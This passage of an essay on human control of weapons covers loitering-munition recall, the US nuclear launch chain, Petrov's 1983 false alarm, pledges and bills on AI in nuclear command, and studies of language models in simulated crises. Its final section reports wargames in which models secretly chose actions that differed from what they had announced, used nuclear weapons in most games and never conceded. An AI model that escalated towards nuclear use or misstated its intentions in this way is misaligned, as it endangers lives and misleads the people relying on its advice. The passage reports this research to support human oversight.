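The benefit of recall depends heavily on how many changes the operator catches. If he has to watch several drones at once and catches only half of the changes, the limit is four minutes instead of ten. If jamming cuts the link a quarter of the time, an operator who would otherwise catch 80 percent catches 60, and the limit falls to about five minutes. An army that advertises an abort function therefore needs to know how often its operators use it when they should. It could measure this in exercises by showing operators video in which a family appears in the yard at different moments before impact.

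The risk depends on the time since the last proper check of the target, which may happen long before or long after the launch. Bode and Watts report that current loitering munitions for use against people can fly for between 15 minutes and six hours. At the same rates, a munition whose target was not checked again would have a 14 percent risk after 15 minutes and a 97 percent risk after six hours. But if an operator studies the target on live video just before the munition dives, the risk builds only during the seconds of the dive. A loitering munition with an attentive operator can therefore be safer than a missile that takes ten minutes to arrive.

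In the strike on the school in Minab, by contrast, the missiles' flight time made little difference, because the site had stopped being part of a military compound years before the launch. The ability to recall a missile would have helped only if it had led somebody to look at the school again.

The chance of a change also depends on the target. An underground command post might change status a hundred times less often than a truck in a farmyard. For the command post, the officer could approve a flight of more than three hours without recall and stay within the same 2 percent limit.

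### Shells cannot be recalled either

The calculation helps answer the most natural objection, that armies have always used weapons they couldn't call back. Nobody thinks a rifle shot is unjustified because the soldier can't stop the bullet. If the target has a 1 percent chance of changing each minute, the chance that it changes before impact is less than 0.02 percent for a bullet that takes a second to arrive and about 0.7 percent for a shell that flies for 40 seconds. Being unable to recall a weapon for such a short time matters little, provided somebody checked the target just before firing.

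This is a good defence of some autonomous weapons. If an operator has examined the truck, and jamming cuts the link for the last 40 seconds of the drone's approach, the drone is no worse in this respect than the shell. The defence fails for a drone that was never in contact with an operator, or that flies for an hour before choosing something to hit. A gunner also knows where the shell should land, whereas the person who launches a searching drone knows only the area and the kind of target, so he could not have checked any particular truck's yard.

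Artillery shells cannot be recovered, but an inquiry into a strike can still question the crew that fired, the observer who reported the target and the officer who gave the order. An autonomous weapon may replace some of those people. If it replaces the observer, it has to supply the evidence the observer would have given.

### Sending the evidence home

Engineers can replace much of that evidence by having the weapon transmit until impact. The last images, the position and the label that the software gave the truck would then survive the drone's destruction. For many inquiries, this would be as good as recovering the drone.

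Weapons have the most trouble transmitting data in the places where armies most want autonomy. Jamming that prevents an operator from steering a drone may also prevent the drone from sending video. A torpedo or a submarine that has to stay hidden may be unable to send anything. A weapon could eject a small recorder before it explodes, but someone would have to find the recorder. A transmission that ends at impact also can't show what happened afterward, such as whether anyone climbed out of a truck that was hit, whereas a reusable drone can stay and film.

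With one-way transmission, the drone can send video but can't receive commands, so the officer also can't recall it. He may watch the family come into the yard and be unable to stop the strike. The video would be excellent evidence of a mistake he could have avoided by choosing a different weapon.

### Limits instead of recall

An army can reduce the need for recall by limiting how long a weapon operates, where it goes and what it may attack. In the example, having an operator who catches 80 percent of changes helps about as much as choosing a target that changes one-fifth as often. A commander who can find such a target, for instance by attacking only in an area that civilians have left, can let a weapon he cannot contact fly for ten minutes instead of two.

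The ICRC proposes such limits. It wants autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, for a limited time and in places without civilians. It contrasts a weapon that recognises a type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger, with one that targets utility trucks converted for soldiers, which could easily hit families fleeing in similar trucks. But it wants these limits in addition to human supervision. It would accept a weapon that nobody can switch off only where supervision is not feasible, and only if the weapon has a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

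According to the ICRC, most existing autonomous weapons already operate within such limits and, apart from mines, almost all are supervised by a human in real time. Loitering munitions are moving away from those limits. Of the 24 models that Bode and Watts studied, 14 were designed for use against people, and manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. The anti-personnel models have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres.

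A limit on the type of target protects civilians only if the type is a military one. The drone in Zaporizhzhia was apparently limited to propane tanks, but these also stand beside petrol pumps that civilians use. Residents there have begun to hang plastic sheets at an angle over their gas tanks, hoping the software will no longer recognise the shape.

Limits also cannot replace recall when something unexpected happens, as with the minelayer full of rescued ferry passengers. With a working link, the commander could have stopped the boat's attack as soon as he heard about the passengers, even if he had not foreseen that possibility.

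Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey argue in Asia Times that an adversary's conduct does not release a state from its own legal obligations. This applies even when an enemy jams every link, which some will say leaves no alternative. Jamming can excuse the lack of a link, because it changes which precautions are feasible, but it can't excuse attacking a place where the weapon is likely to mistake civilians for soldiers. In the valley full of farm lorries, the commander may have to wait, send a crewed aircraft or give up the attack.

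### Can a returning machine answer for a killing?

The comparison with soldiers also involves responsibility. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

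A drone that flew home after such a mistake might provide investigators with better evidence than anyone in the platoon could. It would have the images, the times and the software's labels, while tired soldiers forget, and people in experiments have sincerely explained choices they never made. Ramos thinks AI might also have helped him by pointing out contradictions in what he was hearing.

It does not match what Ramos did when he spoke to his commander. He accepted that others could blame him and ask for his reasons, and he exposed himself to the consequences. A language model could use the drone's log to write a dead farmer's family a convincing apology, but a person would still have to answer for the death. Engineers might retrain the software afterwards, but the family could fairly regard that as maintenance. The answer may change if people one day build machines that can understand blame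 and have something to lose by it, but a drone with an image classifier is not such a machine.

A defender of autonomous weapons can reply that the machine need not be answerable because the commander can answer for what it does. Ramos's case supports this. He had authorised the shots but did not fire them, and he took responsibility without waiting to get home. A commander who launches a one-way drone can do the same. If he had reasons for the launch and recorded them, they can still be examined after the weapon is destroyed.

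When a commander sends a one-way drone that nobody can contact, he is the only person who has to be willing to go through with the killing, and the only one who can be asked why. If he sends a person, at least one other human being has to be willing too and can also be questioned. Ramos's gunners could have held their fire if they had seen something he hadn't, and an inquiry could ask them what they saw and how sure they were. Even a soldier who does not expect to survive his mission can still turn back, as some Japanese suicide pilots did in the Second World War.

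## What reasons are required for nuclear use and going to war?

A US president needs far better reasons to order a nuclear strike than an officer needs to approve a strike on a truck, because the president's order could kill millions of people and nobody can recall the missiles. Yet the officer has to satisfy superiors, military lawyers and possibly a court, while the president has no superior and can order a launch under a procedure that does not require stating any reasons.

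### A launch order step by step

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces this rule to a 1948 policy that left the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required". If an enemy launched missiles at the United States, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. Long before the crisis, military planners have turned the president's general guidance into a set of strike options, and lawyers have checked them against the law of armed conflict. An aide who follows the president everywhere carries a short menu of these options in a briefcase, the "football".
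2. Satellites detect the heat of the launch almost at once, and ground radars may pick up the missiles about ten minutes into their flight. Warning teams tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real.
3. The president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would probably explain the options.
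4. The president picks an option, asks for a different one if there is time, or waits.
5. The president uses a code on a card, the "biscuit", to identify himself to a command centre, probably the one at the Pentagon. The code proves only that the caller is the president.
6. The command centre sends the launch crews an encrypted order of about 150 characters. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes they need.
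7. The crews check the codes and turn their keys. Land-based missiles can leave two minutes after the order arrives, and submarines can fire after about 15.

Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. Votes from two crews are enough to launch them, even if the other six officers all refuse.

Missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near its coast perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope".

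The president does not have to give reasons at any step. Advisers may object, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The lawyers' review comes closest to requiring reasons, but it has the same weakness as the directive for the uncrewed boat, because the lawyers review each option before anyone knows what the crisis will be. They can judge whether a strike on a missile field would be lawful in the circumstances they imagine, but not whether a warning received during the actual crisis is real.

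### What officers may do about an unlawful order

The president could also order a strike when no missiles are incoming, which would give officers time to ask questions. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake. In his view, the officer who takes the president's call should start by saying "we need more information" rather than by saying no.

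US military law requires officers to obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. An officer who refuses an order that proves lawful can face the death penalty in wartime. International law is of limited help in judging whether a nuclear order is lawful. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake.

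Launch crews are much less able to judge whether an order is lawful. An officer in an underground bunker can see that the codes are valid, but he cannot know whether anyone has attacked the United States. He has to assume that his superiors have checked. Stopping an unlawful order therefore depends on a handful of senior officers. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, thinks they would stop a president who wanted to start a nuclear war for no reason. He worries more about a president who behaves erratically during a war, when it is easier to argue that a nuclear strike is lawful.

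Officials have sometimes tried to add their own safeguards. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told officers to check with him or the secretary of state if President Nixon ordered a launch. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told officers to call him if President Trump ordered one. Officers in the launch chain had no duty to obey either instruction.

A bill that Representative Scott Peters introduced in May 2025 would require the defence secretary to certify to Congress that an order for a nuclear first strike was valid and legal. Knight-Boyle objects that this would in effect give an unelected official a veto, and that arguments over whether an attack was already under way could cause dangerous delay. Congress could instead adopt a weaker rule, requiring a president who orders first use to state, on a recorded line, what the strike is for and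 why nothing else would do. This would give nobody a veto and reduce the risk of delay. It would also give the officers who have to judge whether the order is lawful the president's reasons for it.

### Stanislav Petrov's reasons for waiting

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more and rated the information as highly reliable. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the Soviet Union was under attack, and he told them it was a false alarm.

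In later interviews, Stanislav Petrov gave several reasons for judging the missile alert false. His training had taught him that an American first strike would be massive, so five missiles made no sense. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. The ground radars, which were independent of the satellites, showed nothing. He was still far from certain, and once put the chances that the alert was real at about fifty-fifty. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames.

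His reasons were better than fifty-fifty suggests. Suppose that on any given night a false alarm is 100 times as likely as a real attack. Suppose also that only 2 percent of real attacks would begin with five missiles, while half of false alarms would show so few, and that the radars would miss a real attack one time in ten. The odds of a real attack are then:

(1 ÷ 100) × (0.02 ÷ 0.5) × (0.1 ÷ 1) = 1 ÷ 25,000

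The numbers are invented, but each of Petrov's reasons greatly and independently lowers the odds of a real attack. American warning teams compare satellite data with radar data because the two kinds of sensor rely on different physical principles. AI could undermine this check if it merged all the sensor data into one confidence score, since an officer who saw only "87 percent" would not know that the radars had detected nothing.

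Petrov also did not have to show that the alarm was false. Retaliation could not have stopped missiles already in the air, and a Soviet launch in response to a false alarm would have started a nuclear war. Waiting risked losing some Soviet missiles on the ground if the attack was real, but that was a much smaller harm than starting a nuclear war by mistake. Reasonable doubt was therefore enough to justify waiting, while a launch would have required near certainty.

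Petrov controlled no missiles, and his superiors might have waited even if he had reported an attack. By his own account, they later reprimanded him for not keeping up the log. Historians therefore depend heavily on what he remembered years later, and people's memories of their own reasons are not very reliable.

### What governments have promised about human control

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for any action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending nuclear use. By including "informing", it extended the promise from the launch to the warnings and advice that come before it. France and Britain have used almost the same words about their own forces. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed only that humans should control "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

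In December 2025, the UN General Assembly took note of these promises in its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. The Singapore institute RSIS (2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

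Voting against the resolution did not cancel any government's earlier promise to keep humans in control. A government can intend to keep that promise and still not want the UN to supervise how it does so. The United States said it opposed a broader resolution on military AI because that resolution might lead to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

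*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) lists seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that humans will control nuclear use. India repeated the principle at the UN in October 2026 (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). On 4 December 2026, a conference of the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, but all nine boycotted the conference (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control*, 2026).

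No treaty makes any of these promises binding, and outsiders cannot check whether governments keep them. A new US administration can also replace its predecessor's posture review.

### Banning AI from the launch, or limiting it earlier

A president could keep the Biden–Xi promise of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and still rely on AI for almost everything else. Software could classify a warning as an attack, estimate the enemy's intentions, rank the strike options and recommend one. If the president then read out the code, a human would have made the decision, but for reasons that no human had examined.

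The Senate's draft defence bill bars AI from the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but the Arms Control Association points out that it does not ban the use of AI for nuclear targeting. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, introduced in June 2026, would absolutely prohibit using AI to select targets for nuclear weapons or to launch them, according to *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), from her office. An under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve in writing any other AI for nuclear command and control before the military used it. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* adds that the Pentagon would have to notify Congress.

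| Use of AI | 2022 posture review | Biden–Xi statement | Senate draft's nuclear clause | Gillibrand's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of an attack | Human in the loop | Not covered | Not covered | Senior written approval |
| Advice on how to respond | Human in the loop | Not covered | Unclear | Senior written approval |
| Selecting targets | Human in the loop | Not covered | Not covered | Banned |
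| Deciding to launch | Human in the loop | Human control | Banned | Banned |

The last column's entries for warning and advice depend on counting such software as part of nuclear command and control, which seems the natural reading. It may be harder to tell when software has selected a target. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) lists nuclear targeting among the "high-consequence decisions" in which AI may support human judgment but not replace it. If software ranks a list of 20 silos and a planner chooses from it, the software has done much of the selecting even though the planner still makes a choice.

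Banning all use of AI in warning systems would probably be a mistake, because a well-tested program might recognise sunlight on clouds faster than a tired officer. Gillibrand's bill allows AI to be used this way. But although a senior official's written approval would give reasons to trust the system in general, it would not give the president a reason to believe a particular warning.

### Reasons that arrive after the war has begun

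Leaders usually have much longer to decide whether to go to war, and the law does require them to give reasons. But the main reports are due after the fighting starts.

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must report its measures to the Security Council immediately. The Charter does not specify what these reports must contain, and most are short letters. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that failing to report could suggest that a state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence.

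In the United States, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 is more specific. Unless Congress has declared war, a president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours, stating:

- the circumstances that made it necessary
- the constitutional and legislative authority for it
- the estimated scope and duration of the fighting

The president must also consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", but presidents have interpreted this loosely. Unless Congress authorises the fighting, it must normally end within 60 days, with up to 30 more for a safe withdrawal.

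American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025. The United States gave Congress and the Security Council its reasons in letters sent after the attack was over. Trump wrote to Congress on 23 June that the strikes served vital national interests and the collective self-defence of Israel. The letter to the Security Council followed later that week.

A letter of this kind can state the leaders' real reasons, but lawyers can also write it to fit whatever the leaders have done. It has the same weakness as an account an officer gives after he has seen the wreck. A government could reduce the problem by writing the letter before the attack and sending it afterwards. This would not reveal the plan to the enemy, and an inquiry could later compare the letter with what officials had told the leaders.

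### Last resort and proportionality

Last resort and proportionality are two traditional tests of whether a war is justified. A war is a last resort if no peaceful alternative has a reasonable chance of achieving the same just aim. It is proportionate if the harm it will probably do is not excessive compared with what it will probably achieve. This test covers the whole war, so a war can fail it even if every attack is proportionate.

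Britain's inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how intelligence affects both tests. Sir John Chilcot's committee concluded in 2016 that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options, and that ministers had presented judgments about Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty.

AI could make that false certainty worse. Suppose a cabinet receives an AI forecast that negotiations have a 90 percent chance of failing. An army can test how well a system identifies rocket launchers by using images of thousands of trucks, but nobody has thousands of similar crises on which to test this forecast. A good record on smaller political forecasts would be weak evidence that the system can predict a rare event. If the system predicts that the other side will refuse an offer, the government can often test the prediction by making the offer, and it should not rely on the prediction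 instead.

Proportionality requires even harder predictions. Weaver gave Knight-Boyle the example of a nuclear strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million Americans. He considered this proportionate, provided that the president could demonstrate to lawyers that the strike would have that effect. This condition is essential because hardly anyone would accept killing 7 million people for a 5 percent chance of saving 170 million. Yet planners who simply multiplied the lives saved by the chance of saving them would find the strike worthwhile whenever that chance was above 7 ÷ 170, or about 4 percent.

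The strike might also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Suppose the chance of a Russian attack is 20 percent if the United States waits and 30 percent if it strikes, because surviving Russian forces may retaliate. Striking then adds 17 million expected American deaths to the 7 million Russian ones. Whether the strike saves lives depends on which probability is higher, and no one can determine that from data. An AI adviser should therefore show how its recommendation changes with its assumptions. If a small change in assumptions would reverse a recommendation to strike, that recommendation gives the leader little reason to do so.

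### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test what language models advise or do in such crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from it. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent an accident.

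| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of games without a time limit and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. But a president may have less than ten minutes to decide, so tests without a deadline could make a model look safer than it is.

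No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The most restrained choice any of them made was to return to the starting position. Recognising a danger did not necessarily make them cautious. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, and threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn.

Jensen and colleagues used a simpler test. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising and how they described the situation. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, choosing from fixed options. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of responses, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were recommendations to threaten.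 Each model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

The two studies differ strikingly, especially on Claude, although they tested different versions of it. In Payne's games, the models played leaders in a contest that one side would win, and each move could provoke a stronger reply. Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation at a time. It would be unwise to infer from Payne's games that models would urge a real president to use nuclear weapons, or from Jensen and colleagues' study that they are safe advisers. Neither study gave the same task to human leaders for comparison.

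The second study also found that the models' advice was inconsistent across repeated runs. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. The models also recommended nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of responses) than when advising the United States (10 percent). This difference does not necessarily show bias, since states have different nuclear doctrines.

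If a model's answers vary from run to run, an adviser could choose the one he wanted. If the model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five on average, an adviser who asks it five times has a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8^5) of getting that recommendation at least once. He could show the president only that answer. Staff should therefore ask the model repeatedly and report the full range of answers, and the record should include every run.

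### Could AI give leaders more options?

The best argument for using AI in these decisions is that leaders often have too few options, and AI could suggest better ones. The first memorandum that President Truman read about the atomic bomb, in April 1945, assumed that the United States would use it against Japan. Today the nuclear football gives a president few options, and Strategic Command can add only fairly small strikes at short notice. Kehler called the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 a "failure of imagination", because people had planned for what they expected. A model could quickly suggest possibilities that tired or like-minded advisers had missed.

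There is some evidence for this. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, and let the models suggest something else. The models suggested an alternative in 40 of 136 responses. In the arms-control scenarios, where the original choice was only whether to cooperate, all 14 alternatives were forms of conditional cooperation. But the experts could match most of the 40 suggestions to an option already on the list, so the models were usually adding conditions to existing options or combining them.

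The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how valuable additional options can be. On the first day, President Kennedy and most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike. Over the following days they decided on a naval blockade, and Kennedy later secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement. This was a concession, a kind of option that the models in Payne's games had but never chose.

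Asking a model to list options may therefore be more useful than asking it what to do. Staff could ask it for possible concessions, offers the other side could accept without humiliation, and ways to gain time, then have people who know the other government assess them. In 1962 Kennedy had 13 days to develop and assess options. A president with ten minutes would have to rely on options staff had prepared beforehand, which should always include waiting.
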